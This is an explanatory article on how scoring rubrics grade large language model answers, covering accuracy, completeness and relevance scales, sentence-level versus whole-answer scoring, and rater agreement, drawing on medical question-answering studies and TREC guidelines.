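# Scoring rubrics for large language model answers: accuracy, relevance, readability and rater agreement

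## What a scoring rubric is and how an answer gets its number

A scoring rubric is a set of written rules for what to judge in an answer and what each score means. Researchers use rubrics to grade the free-text answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A grader usually gives each answer a small whole number, such as 0, 1 or 2, for each of several qualities. Common qualities are accuracy (are the facts right?), relevance (does the answer address the question?) and readability (can the intended reader follow it?). Researchers then compare models by their average scores.

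A computer can grade a multiple-choice test by matching the model's choices to an answer key. Free text is harder to grade because a good answer can take many forms. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied the grading of medical answers using real patient questions, including "what causes ringworm?" A physician and OpenAI's GPT-4 both answered that question, in mostly different words. The physician said that fungi cause it, described the rash and mentioned antifungal drugs, all in four short sentences. GPT-4 named three kinds of fungus and added advice on hygiene.

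People have to read the answers because programs that compare wording can miss differences in meaning. BLEU, developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, developed for summarization, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. But adding "not" to a sentence about drug safety changes only one word and reverses the advice. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and concluded that automatic measures cannot fully assess generated text or its clinical usefulness. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, add that matching against fixed answers misses whether a reply suits its situation.

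### From question to score

In *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023), 33 physicians wrote questions in their own specialties and graded ChatGPT's replies. One physician asked which oral antibiotics can treat MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. ChatGPT listed seven drugs and recommended laboratory testing and a specialist's advice.

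Some studies give the grader a reference answer. In *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of OpenBioLLM in neurology* (2025), two doctors scored accuracy from 0 to 2 against answers by a book's author. Goodman and colleagues supplied no reference answer, and each physician relied on their own expertise.

The physician scored the MRSA answer on two criteria, accuracy and completeness. A criterion is one quality that a rater, usually a person but sometimes another language model, judges separately. Each criterion has its own scale, and each level of the scale should have an anchor, which is a description or example of what earns that level. The accuracy scale ran from 1 for completely incorrect to 6 for completely correct, and the anchor for 3 was an answer with roughly equal parts correct and incorrect. The completeness scale ran from 1 to 3, with 1 for an answer that lacked significant parts.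 The MRSA answer got a 3 for accuracy and a 1 for completeness. The physician explained that some of the listed drugs do not come in oral form and that the list left out trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, one of the most important oral treatments.

A rubric can also make one score depend on another. When asked to stage a melanoma, ChatGPT answered IA instead of IB. Although only one letter was wrong, the answer got the lowest accuracy score because the question asked only for the stage. Under this rubric, completely incorrect answers got no completeness score, so this one got only an accuracy score.

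A single physician graded each answer to the main set of 180 questions. Many studies use several raters and must combine their scores. The two doctors in the neurology study worked independently, took their disagreements to a third assessor, and recorded one agreed score. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, from October 2026, five raters graded six chatbots on 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease, and the researchers compared the chatbots on the mean of the five ratings. If three raters give scores of 2, 2 and 1, the mean of 1.67 shows that they disagreed, but an agreed score of 2 would not.

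The last step is to average the scores over all the questions. Goodman and colleagues averaged the MRSA answer's 3 with the other scores in their main set and got a mean accuracy of 4.4 out of 6. A study can require thousands of ratings. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) asked six models 50 questions about oral cancer, three times each. Three reviewers rated the 900 answers, which made 2,700 ratings.

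All of these scales are ordinal, meaning that the order of the scores matters but the steps between them need not be equal. A 2 is better than a 1, but not twice as good. If a 0, 1, 2 scale is relabelled 1, 2, 3, the answers stay the same, but the top score goes from double the middle score to one and a half times it. On the six-level accuracy scale, going from 5 to 6 may take the correction of one small slip, while going from 1 to 3 takes an answer from entirely wrong to half right, and no one has shown that this two-point gain is exactly twice the one-point gain.

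Averaging treats the steps between scores as equal, whether or not they are. Suppose one model scores 1, "partly correct", on all ten questions, and another scores 2 on five of them and 0 on the other five. Both average 1.0, although a patient would have good reason to care which model was answering.

### Whole answers, sentences and checklists

Raters can apply a rubric to a complete answer or to pieces of it. Another patient in the Bologna and colleagues collection asked whether the acne drug Accutane (isotretinoin) is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. The physician explained in five sentences that the drug is not an antibiotic, that it treats severe acne, that it can cause severe birth defects, that a patient needs a negative pregnancy test first and two forms of birth control during treatment, and that anyone pregnant or planning a pregnancy should ask about alternatives.

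Now imagine a chatbot that gives the same reply with one mistake: it tells the patient that one form of birth control is enough.

A whole-answer score is one score per criterion for the complete answer. The rater reads all five sentences, weighs the mistake against the rest, and perhaps gives a 1 out of 2 for accuracy.

For a sentence-level score, the rater scores each sentence and the researchers combine the results. Here the sentences might get 2, 2, 2, 0 and 2, which gives a fairly high mean of 1.6. Under a stricter rule, where one false sentence fails the whole answer, the result is 0. The final score therefore depends on the rule as well as the raters' judgments.

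A checklist rubric lists specific requirements, and the rater marks each as met or not met, sometimes with a middle mark for partly met. For this question, the checklist could require an answer to state that isotretinoin is not an antibiotic, warn of birth defects, and advise two forms of birth control. The faulty answer meets two of the three. A checklist helps catch omissions, which a rater marking sentence by sentence can easily miss because there is no sentence to mark. However, a false claim that nobody anticipated may not lower the score. Checklists can also grow long. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test for AI agents that write research reports, has 2,593 criteria in total, and its developers tried marking them both with and without a middle level.

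Whole-answer scales are the most common type of rubric in medicine. Of the 71 health studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 24 used a five-point scale, five used a three-point scale, and only two relied on a checklist alone. Papers often call such a scale a "Likert scale", a name originally used for questionnaires with levels from "disagree" to "agree".

### Where the scales come from

Researchers were grading machine-written text long before chatbots. For a 1966 report to the US government on machine translation, judges rated translations from Russian on a nine-point scale for intelligibility and a ten-point scale for fidelity to the original. Each point on both scales had a written description.

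The field later settled on two five-point scales, which resemble today's accuracy and readability scores. Adequacy measures how much of the meaning of a human reference translation survives, from none to all. Fluency runs from incomprehensible to flawless English. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) ran an evaluation with more than 100 judges. The judges had no instructions on how to quantify meaning, or on how many grammatical errors separate one level of fluency from the next. Many made up their own rules of thumb or used the scale only to rank translations. The two scores were also so closely correlated that the authors suspected the distinction might be false. As an alternative, they had judges rank several translations of one sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed.

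Relevance scores developed separately, in the testing of search engines. Assessors there traditionally judged each document as either relevant or not relevant. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2000), in *IR evaluation methods for retrieving highly relevant documents*, argued that a search method deserves credit for finding the highly relevant ones. At about the same time, the organizers of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations in the United States, had assessors sort web pages into three levels, listed in TREC's *Main Web Relevance Judgments* as highly relevant, relevant and not relevant. The official scoring still used only two levels. Voorhees (2001), in *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, found that search systems ranked differently depending on which documents counted as relevant. The assessors had also picked a best page for each topic, and they frequently disagreed about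 it.

Expert grading of chatbots began to grow quickly in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Yang and colleagues searched for health studies published from 2016 on and found none that qualified before 2023, six from that year, 32 from 2024 and 33 from the first seven months of 2025. ChatGPT appeared in 70 of the 71, and most panels had five raters or fewer. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others, and five studies didn't define their criteria at all. Other papers call readability clarity, comprehensibility or fluency, and often call accuracy "correctness", so readers need to check how each study defines its terms before comparing them.

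### The *Read before Generate* study

*Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows the whole procedure on a small scale. The paper introduces RBG, a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages, estimates which sentences hold evidence, and writes a paragraph-length answer, and tests whether it beats an earlier system, FiD. On one dataset of nearly 7,000 search-engine questions, RBG scored 24.72 and FiD 24.64 for word overlap with reference answers, so this measure hardly separated the two.

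So they had people score the two systems' answers to a sample of 50 questions. Three raters, from a group of 15 computer science researchers and students, scored each answer. They saw the two systems' answers in random order and gave each a separate score of 1, 2 or 3 for fluency, relevance and factual correctness. To judge correctness, they checked every factual statement against Wikipedia, other web pages and the reference answer.

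The paper gives scored examples instead of a written description of each score level. One question was about the effects of hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid gland. An answer that defined the condition and described the gland, but didn't mention the effects, got a 3 for correctness and a 1 for relevance. A second answer listed symptoms and got a 3 for both. However, the first symptom it listed was weight gain, and hyperthyroidism usually causes weight loss, so a panel of doctors might well have given it less than the top mark for correctness.

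The raters' average scores are below, along with the share of comparisons in which they preferred one system or called a tie.

| Criterion | FiD, mean score | RBG, mean score | Preferred FiD | Preferred RBG | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2.62 | 2.70 | 12% | 26% | 62% |
| Relevance | 2.34 | 2.50 | 18% | 48% | 34% |
| Correctness | 2.07 | 2.41 | 4% | 62% | 34% |

Human raters saw a difference that barely showed in the word-overlap scores, and it was largest for correctness. Part of this contrast between the ratings and the overlap scores may come from the sample, which probably gave extra weight to questions with well-matched passages, where RBG did best. The ratings are also partly relative, because Su and colleagues told the raters to make their scores reflect, as far as possible, which of the two answers was better. A 2 could therefore partly mean "better than the other answer,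 which got a 1".

The raters agreed most on fluency, both in this comparison and in two further ones that tested parts of RBG. They agreed less on relevance and correctness, which Su and colleagues attributed to the complicated facts in the answers. For factual matters, they recommended relying mainly on pairwise preference, the share of comparisons that each system wins, instead of average scores. Callison-Burch and colleagues had moved in the same direction when evaluating translations. But this study provides little evidence for the recommendation. Su and colleagues measured agreement on preferences, and for correctness it was very low in the two further comparisons. They did not test whether raters would have agreed even less on the 1-to-3 scores.

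Without figures for rater agreement, a reader cannot tell whether a different rater would have given an answer the same score, and many authors leave them out. Bologna and colleagues looked at 14 studies in which experts had graded medical answers and found that four reported how well the raters agreed and only one released the ratings themselves. The sample is small, and practice may be improving, since the neurology, oral cancer and kidney disease studies of 2025 and 2026 all report agreement.

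## What a three-point accuracy score means

Many accuracy scales have three levels: 0 for incorrect, 1 for partly correct and 2 for correct. The middle level is the hardest to interpret, because very different answers can get it.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot when a baby can start eating peanut, and in what form. Current advice is to start at around six months with smooth peanut butter or ground peanut. Whole peanuts are a choking hazard for young children, and parents of babies with severe eczema or an egg allergy should talk to a doctor first. A rater could reasonably give a 1 to any of these answers:

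| Flaw | What the chatbot tells the parent |
|---|---|
| Minor error | All the current advice, but also that peanuts are tree nuts (they are legumes) |
| Serious error among true statements | The right age and the eczema warning, but also that whole peanuts are fine |
| Omission | The right age and form, with nothing about eczema or egg allergy |
| Outdated claim | The right form, but to wait until age three, as American pediatricians advised for high-risk children in 2000 |
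| Correct but unspecific | To start "sometime in the first year, in a safe form" |

A parent could follow the first answer without harm. Following the second could kill the baby.

Researchers differ in how they treat these flaws. A vague but true answer, for example, can get the bottom, middle or top mark, depending on who grades it. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) presents a test of factual completeness in which the answer "between 250 and 300 cu in" only partially meets the requirement, because the range is right but too vague to be useful. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a language model to grade answers to legal questions. For 10.8% of the answers, the model chose "incorrect" where human raters chose "correct", and some of these answers were true but underspecified.

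*SleuthBench* (2026), a test based on tables of data, has a "partial" grade for incomplete lists and for answers that get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. But it counts partial answers the same as wrong ones when calculating a model's accuracy. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which covers questions about scholarly papers, distinguishes partly incorrect answers that have the right general idea but a wrong value or term from those based on a subtle misreading of the paper's main content.

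Outdated claims are hard to score because they were once correct, and a rater who learned the old advice might not notice the error. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, point out that a model may reflect the medical consensus of the period its training text comes from, although they rarely saw this happen.

A single middle level can hide the difference between a usable answer and one that contains errors. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a supplementary tool for pituitary adenomas* (2025), a study on tumors of the pituitary gland, used a scale with two middle levels. Of ChatGPT's 256 answers, 143 were correct, 68 were "partially correct but usable", 19 mixed correct and incorrect information, and 26 were completely incorrect. A three-level scale would have scored both the 68 and the 19 as 1, for a mean of about 1.46 out of 2. If the usable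 answers counted as correct, the mean would be 1.72. The study classed 82% of the answers as reliable by counting the correct and usable ones together, although only 56% were correct.

Raters also disagree about the boundary between 1 and 2. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a university chatbot that explains how to postpone an exam. Three raters scored its answers from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness, meaning whether the chatbot's source documents supported the answer. All three gave the same groundedness score to 35 of 39 answers, but the same correctness score to only 24 of 43. On correctness, they often split between 1 and 2. This is probably partly because they could check groundedness against a fixed set of documents, while for correctness they also had to decide how large a flaw had to be before they deducted a point. One remedy is to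 drop the middle level, which raised agreement between human and model graders in *ResearchRubrics*.

### Nine true statements and one false one

Now suppose the chatbot answers the parent in ten statements, and nine are true:

- Babies can have peanut from around six months.
- They should already be eating other solid foods.
- Smooth peanut butter stirred into porridge works well.
- The first serving should be small.
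- The baby should be well that day.
- Hives, swelling and vomiting can be signs of an allergy.
- Trouble breathing is an emergency.
- A baby who tolerates peanut should keep eating it regularly.
- Babies with severe eczema or an egg allergy should see a doctor first.

The tenth statement is false. In one version the chatbot calls peanuts tree nuts, and in the other it tells the parent that whole peanuts are fine. Here are the scores under five possible rules:

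| Rule | "Peanuts are tree nuts" | "Whole peanuts are fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Any error fails the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Any mix of true and false gets the middle score | 1 | 1 |
| The majority of statements decides | 2 | 2 |
| The worst error decides | 1 | 0 |
| Match to a reference answer | 2 | 1 |

Versions of all five rules are in use. Bologna and colleagues used the strictest to turn sentence scores into a verdict on the whole answer. Under the grading instructions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), one wrong item likewise fails the whole list when a question has several right answers.

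The second rule resembles the middle level of the five-point truthfulness scale in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026). That level is for answers that mix correct and incorrect claims, and the lowest level is for an answer that "states a clear falsehood or a common misconception as fact". The whole-peanut answer fits both descriptions, so one careful grader could give it a 3 and another a 1.

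A majority rule is more lenient. Johnson, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses*, used a six-point scale and also tried grouping its levels in pairs to make three. An answer with nine true statements out of ten could be rated "nearly all correct", which is level 5 and falls in the top group. A rater who goes by the proportion alone could put both versions of the peanut answer there.

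To apply the fourth rule, raters must judge how much an error matters. In *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* (Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), pharmacists graded answers about blood-thinning drugs on a five-point scale. An answer scores 3 if it has minor factual errors but nothing misleading enough to matter clinically, and 1 if it has major errors or clinically misleading statements. But the description of level 1 also begins with "completely inaccurate", which doesn't fit an answer with nine correct statements.

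The last rule depends on what the reference answer contains. In the table, the reference is "From around six months, as smooth peanut butter, never whole." It doesn't mention tree nuts, so the error about them doesn't lower the score. The whole-peanut answer agrees with the reference on age and form but contradicts it on whole nuts, so it is a partial match. Some matching rules don't settle how to grade such an answer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the grading model had to accept an answer if any part of it agreed with the correct answer and reject an answer that directly contradicted it, and both instructions apply to the whole-peanut answer.

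A reference answer gives raters something definite to agree on. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked two pathologists to compare four chatbots' conclusions in 118 real cases with the official expert opinions. The researchers measured agreement between the pathologists with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. Kappa was between 0.67 and 0.82 for the accuracy of the conclusions, but only 0.50 to 0.58 for the quality of the reasoning.

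Raters can also count errors. In *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA*, Bolton, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave a 5 for no medical errors, a 4 for one, a 3 for two, down to a 1 for four or more. They wanted more detail than the yes-or-no questions of earlier work, which could not distinguish an answer with one minor error from an answer full of errors. If the tree-nut slip counts as a medical error, both peanut answers get a 4. But physicians in the study also scored possible harm, from 5 for none to 1 for death or life-threatening injury, and the whole-peanut answer would score very low on that scale.

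For a patient or a parent, the worst error usually matters more than the proportion of true statements. But severity is hard to judge reliably. Singhal and colleagues cite evidence that physicians differ substantially in their estimates of harm, even when they know the clinical details. A separate harm score at least lets readers see that judgment.

The choice of rule may matter less when researchers average over many answers. In *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* (2024), emergency physicians estimated what share of each answer was accurate and also counted its major and minor inaccuracies. When answers were grouped by medical condition, both measures ranked the ten conditions, including headache and fainting, in nearly the same order of accuracy. This gives some support to comparisons between topics, but it doesn't establish what a single answer's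 score means.

### Published accuracy scales

Singhal and colleagues, a team at Google, introduced MultiMedQA, a collection of medical questions, together with twelve questions for clinicians to answer about each reply. Bologna and colleagues describe the resulting scales for correctness and harm as having three levels. For correctness, clinicians said whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, opposed it, or concerned a question on which no clear consensus existed. The third option is easily misread as "partly correct", but it describes the state of medical knowledge. An answer that follows the consensus except for one slip has no obvious place on this scale.

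The clinicians recorded such slips under other questions. They noted whether the answer contained anything it shouldn't and whether it left out anything it should have included, and they rated any omission as having great or little clinical importance. The grades for harm, which the researchers based on a US health agency's form, were no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe or life-threatening injury, and death. Clinicians judged the likelihood of harm separately.

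Johnson and colleagues introduced the six-point scale in a February 2023 preprint, and Goodman and colleagues published the final version of the same study that October. Level 2 means an answer is more incorrect than correct, and level 4 means it is more correct than incorrect. The main tests used an early ChatGPT, so the accuracy results are out of date, but *Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2025) used the study's scales nearly word for word to compare a later ChatGPT with Google search.

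On their three-point completeness scale, an answer that covers every part of the question with the minimum necessary information gets a 2. A 3 requires information or context beyond what the physician expected. In the main set, 53% of the answers got a 3. A short answer that leaves out nothing the patient needs can score only 2, so a mean score below 3 does not by itself show that information was missing.

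Johnson and colleagues also found that agreement was higher with fewer levels. Two physicians graded 44 answers about melanoma and cancer immunotherapy. Kappa for accuracy was 0.3 on the six-point scale and 0.5 after the researchers grouped the levels into three. With so few answers, the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped (0.1 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.8). The researchers noted that the difference between a 4 and a 5 may be small. In the published version, they conceded that grading degrees of accuracy can introduce ambiguity in medicine, where information has to be strictly accurate.

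The middle of the scale thus means something different in each of these studies:

| Study | Levels for accuracy | Meaning of the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | 3 | No clear consensus exists |
| Goodman and colleagues | 6 | 3: about equally correct and incorrect; 4: more correct than incorrect |
| Bolton and colleagues | 5 | Two medical errors |
| *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* | 5 | A mix of correct and incorrect claims |
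| Khan and colleagues | 5 | Minor factual errors, none clinically misleading |
| Bologna and colleagues | 5, later merged into 3 | Neutral |

An answer with two dangerous mistakes could score 3 out of 5 for accuracy under Bolton and colleagues' rubric, whereas a 3 under Khan and colleagues' rubric is supposed to mean that the answer has none.

### Omissions: accuracy or completeness?

An answer can be entirely true and still leave out what the reader most needs. Some researchers lower the accuracy score for this, while others score completeness separately.

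Separate scores can reveal changes that a combined score would hide. The Google team compared Flan-PaLM, a general model, with Med-PaLM, a version adapted to medicine. In the journal version of their paper, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), they report that clinicians found important omissions in 47.6% of Flan-PaLM's answers and 15.3% of Med-PaLM's, but the share with incorrect or inappropriate content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%. On a combined scale, the drop in omissions could easily have hidden the rise in errors. The team suggested that Med-PaLM's more detailed answers left out less but had more room for mistakes. Researchers who score individual claims make the same distinction by measuring precision (the share of claims that are true) and recall (the share of needed facts that the answer includes).

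Even so, combined scales are common. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), raters compared a model's suggested corrective actions with the recorded ones, and both missing and incorrect actions lowered the same score. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026), a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, only answers that were both comprehensive and accurate got the top score, and 426 of 560 chatbot answers did. Readers cannot tell from that total how many of the other 134 contained errors and how many were only incomplete.

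Some omissions can reasonably be treated as inaccuracies. If the parent had mentioned the baby's severe eczema, "start at six months" without advice to see a doctor would be bad advice, even though it is right for most babies. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (2025), a tutorial for medical researchers that draws on the review by Tam and colleagues, lists omission and distortion as forms of falsification.

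Even when accuracy and completeness have separate scales, an omission can lower both scores. Khan and colleagues print four answers to the question of whether a patient can drink alcohol while taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The answer written by experts got a 5 for accuracy, and the three written by chatbots each got a 4. The explanations describe all three chatbot answers as medically accurate and mention only omissions, such as the size of a serving or a warning about binge drinking. These omissions had already lowered each answer's completeness score by at least one point, and they seem to have lowered its accuracy score by a point as well.

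Something similar may have happened with the MRSA answer that Goodman and colleagues used as an example. Of the seven drugs ChatGPT listed, five come in oral form, but daptomycin and telavancin are available only by injection. By count, the list was more correct than incorrect, which would be a 4. The physician gave it a 3 and mentioned the missing drug in the explanation. But the physician may simply have thought that two unusable drugs out of seven were a serious mistake.

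Raters also find it harder to agree on omissions, because they have to imagine what a complete answer would contain. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up to the Med-PaLM study, three raters scored each answer on twelve questions. Kappa was above 0.8 for ten of them and above 0.6 for the other two, which asked about missing and unnecessary content. Law examiners can also disagree about how much a single omission matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), an exam answer reached the right conclusions without naming the relevant section of the law. One examiner gave it a 1.0, and two others gave it a 7.0 and an 8.0.

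Separate scores for errors and omissions are the better default, because developers fix the two in different ways. A rubric can make an exception for an omission that makes the remaining advice bad for the person who asked. The rubric needs to state that exception, or some raters will apply it and others won't.

### Whole answers against single sentences

Bologna and colleagues tested whether physicians agree more when they score sentences instead of whole answers. For each of 100 patient questions from a health app, they collected one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Meta's Llama 3.1, for a total of 300 question-answer pairs. They hired six physicians through a freelance site and divided them into two groups of three, and each group scored half of the pairs. The physicians alternated between blocks of whole answers and blocks of sentences. When scoring sentences, they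 judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer and could see the rest of the answer for context.

The physicians rated correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicates risks on five levels, from "disagree" to "agree". The researchers later reduced these to three levels by merging "partially agree" with "agree" and "partially disagree" with "disagree", leaving "neutral" in the middle. They said the finer distinctions had added variation without adding value. As a result, an answer with a small slip, which might get a 1 in another study, could easily get the top score in this one.

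The first figure in each cell below is for whole answers and the second is for sentences. The agreement column shows kappa, and the other columns show mean scores from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Agreement | Physicians' answers | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Relevance | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.94 / 0.74 |
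| Communicates risks | 0.24 / 0.43 | 0.03 / 0.29 | 0.20 / 0.31 | 0.38 / 0.31 |

Agreement on correctness was higher when the physicians rated individual sentences, although the type of kappa the researchers used is also high when nearly all scores are the same, as they were here. Agreement stayed at 0.88 when the researchers failed every answer that contained an incorrect sentence. With both methods, the physicians agreed poorly on how well the answers communicated risks.

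The correctness scores changed even more. Physicians' own answers came last when the raters scored whole answers and first when they scored each sentence separately. The two models stayed above 0.9 with both methods, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher than Llama only in the sentence scores.

Bologna and colleagues suggest that length is the reason. The physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Raters may have assumed that longer answers had more substance, or may have preferred the way the models presented information, and scoring one sentence at a time could have reduced that effect. The researchers call this a hypothesis and did not test it by, for example, lengthening the physicians' answers or shortening the models'.

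Omissions could also explain the gap. Almost every sentence the raters checked in the physicians' answers was correct, so false statements can hardly account for a whole-answer score of 0.78. The instructions counted covering all of the patient's concerns as part of relevance, but raters may have lowered correctness for omissions too, as the pharmacists in the warfarin example seem to have done. Sentence scoring tends to miss omissions. If this is what happened, the whole-answer scores partly measured completeness, and the shorter answers may have deserved some of their lower marks. Both explanations could be true, and the published scores are not enough to separate their effects.

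Sentence scoring took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for whole-answer scoring. The physicians found it harder and more mentally demanding, but also less frustrating, and they were equally confident in both kinds of score. To save time, the researchers tried using only three sentences per answer. This took about as long as whole-answer scoring, and the results correlated strongly (above 0.8) with those from six sentences, partly because the three sentences were among the six.

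Checking three sentences per answer may be enough to compare models over many answers, but it is a poor safety check on any one answer. If the peanut answer has ten sentences and one is false, a random sample of three will leave out the false one 70% of the time, and a sample of six will leave it out 40% of the time.

When the physicians scored six of the answers a second time, however, they repeated their own correctness scores more often for whole answers (97%) than for sentences (86%). Six answers are too few to support a conclusion, and the researchers drew none. They also gave both sets of instructions to GPT-4o, and the sentence-level instructions did not consistently bring its scores closer to the physicians'. All the questions concerned primary care, so specialist topics might give different results.

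The physicians agreed much more on relevance when they rated whole answers than when they rated single sentences. The fact that isotretinoin is a form of vitamin A does not answer a patient's question about whether the drug could harm a baby, but it may be useful background in an answer that does. One physician called the highlighted sentences "kind of tricky" because they had to be put in context. Bologna and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness by sentence and relevance by whole answer.

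## Scoring relevance and readability

An answer can be relevant in several senses. It can be on topic, answer the actual question, cover every part of that question, and leave out extra matter. Take again the parent who asks when a baby can start eating peanut, and in what form:

| Answer | On topic | Answers the question | Covers both parts | No extra matter | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
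| "Peanut is a common cause of food allergy." | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| "From around six months." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "From around six months, as smooth peanut butter." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "From around six months, as smooth peanut butter. Peanuts grow underground." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "From around six months, as whole peanuts." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

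The sentence about allergy is accurate but irrelevant to what the parent wants to know. The whole-peanut answer is perfectly relevant and dangerously wrong.

Researchers disagree on which of these senses a relevance score should measure. In *Quantifying Human-Perceived Answer Utility in Non-factoid Question Answering*, Cambazoglu, Baranova and colleagues (2021) had 12 people rate answers to their own questions, and counted an answer as relevant if it was about the subject of the question. By that definition, the allergy sentence is relevant. The raters scored coverage separately, as completeness, and extra material as brevity.

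In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, Kara and Işık (2026) used a stricter definition of relevance to compare three chatbots' answers to questions about recovery from spinal surgery. An answer had to be focused and address the question directly to get the top score of 4. Minor digressions reduced the score to 3, and the fact about peanuts growing underground would probably do the same. Mostly off-topic or generic answers got a 1, and the allergy sentence might too.

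An answer that gives only the age loses points for completeness under both of these rubrics. It would lose points for relevance under the rubric of Bologna and colleagues, who counted coverage of all the patient's concerns as part of relevance.

If a study can score only one of these senses of relevance, the most useful is probably whether the answer addresses the question, because readers can skip an irrelevant fact, such as how peanuts grow, but can't supply a missing answer.

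### Answers about hospital stays

In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) scored that sense directly. They tested 28 AI systems on 100 cases. Each case paired a real question from a public health forum with an excerpt from the hospital record of a similar patient. The systems had to answer in about 75 words and cite sentences from the record. Three medical students from a pool of 26 rated each of the 2,800 answers, and a physician reviewed the students' first few ratings.

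For the criterion "answers the question", a full, direct and explicit answer scored "yes". An incomplete or implied answer scored "partially", and a response that did not answer even indirectly scored "no". In one example from the guidelines, a patient asks whether to worry about some symptoms, and the response "Sometimes these symptoms occur with mild infections" scores "partially" because it is vague. In another, a patient asks whether a recovery is taking a normal amount of time, and the response "Staying hydrated is important after any illness" scores "no".

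The students also judged whether each answer used the record and whether it used general medical knowledge. For these two criteria, the third label was for answers that contradicted the record or contained incorrect knowledge.

| Criterion | Share of each label | All three raters agreed | Average agreement between two raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | Yes 45.5%, partially 31.4%, no 23.1% | 40.2% | 58.1% | 0.35 |
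| Uses the record | Yes 82.6%, no 10.0%, refutes 7.3% | 66.0% | 76.5% | 0.22 |
| Uses general knowledge | Yes 27.3%, no 68.9%, conflicting 3.8% | 45.0% | 62.2% | 0.16 |

The students agreed more often on use of the record, but kappa was lower because most answers got a "yes", so the students would often have agreed by chance.

When the students disagreed about whether an answer addressed the question, they were mostly split between "yes" and "partially". After Soni and Demner-Fushman merged those two labels, all three students agreed on 75.7% of answers, up from 40.2%, and kappa rose to 0.55.

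In one question, the child of an 88-year-old woman who had been hospitalized after hitting her head asked whether the antibiotics she received there had been necessary. According to the record, a chest X-ray showed that she was developing pneumonia, and she improved on the drugs. One system replied that she was given antibiotics "because there is no information available" about whether they were necessary, which does not answer the question. Another replied that the antibiotics were a precaution against infection after the head injury. This answers the question directly, but the record contradicts it.

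The guidelines may have caused some of the disagreement about the record. In their main worked example, a system tells someone that the symptoms of viral meningitis can come and go. The guidelines mark this as contradicting the record, on the grounds that the record had ruled out viral meningitis. But the excerpt also describes the meningitis as "likely caused by a virus", so a careful student could have disagreed with the official label.

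### Relevant documents and relevant answers

Assessors judging a search engine's results can call a document relevant if it contains something useful on the topic, even though the searcher still has to find the useful part. A forty-page guideline on food allergy is relevant for the parent even if only one paragraph is about when to start, but it would be useless as a chatbot's answer.

TREC's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs*, written for its 2024 BioGen task on biomedical questions, distinguish between the two kinds of relevance. Raters break an answer into assertions, each stating a single fact, and compare each assertion with the documents the system cited for it. They label each document as supporting the assertion, contradicting it, neutral (on topic, but neither confirming nor refuting it) or not relevant, so a document that contradicts an assertion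 still counts as relevant.

In a separate step, the raters label what each assertion contributes to the answer:

- Required: a complete answer needs it.
- Borderline: it is good to know but not needed, such as an experimental treatment when the question is about established ones.
- Unnecessary: it is trivial, off the point or likely to overload the reader.
- Inappropriate: it could harm the patient.

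A cited document can fully support a statement about the causes of a disease, but the statement is still unnecessary if the question was about treatments. Labels like these depend on the rest of the answer. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, single sentences were hard to rate for relevance for the same reason.

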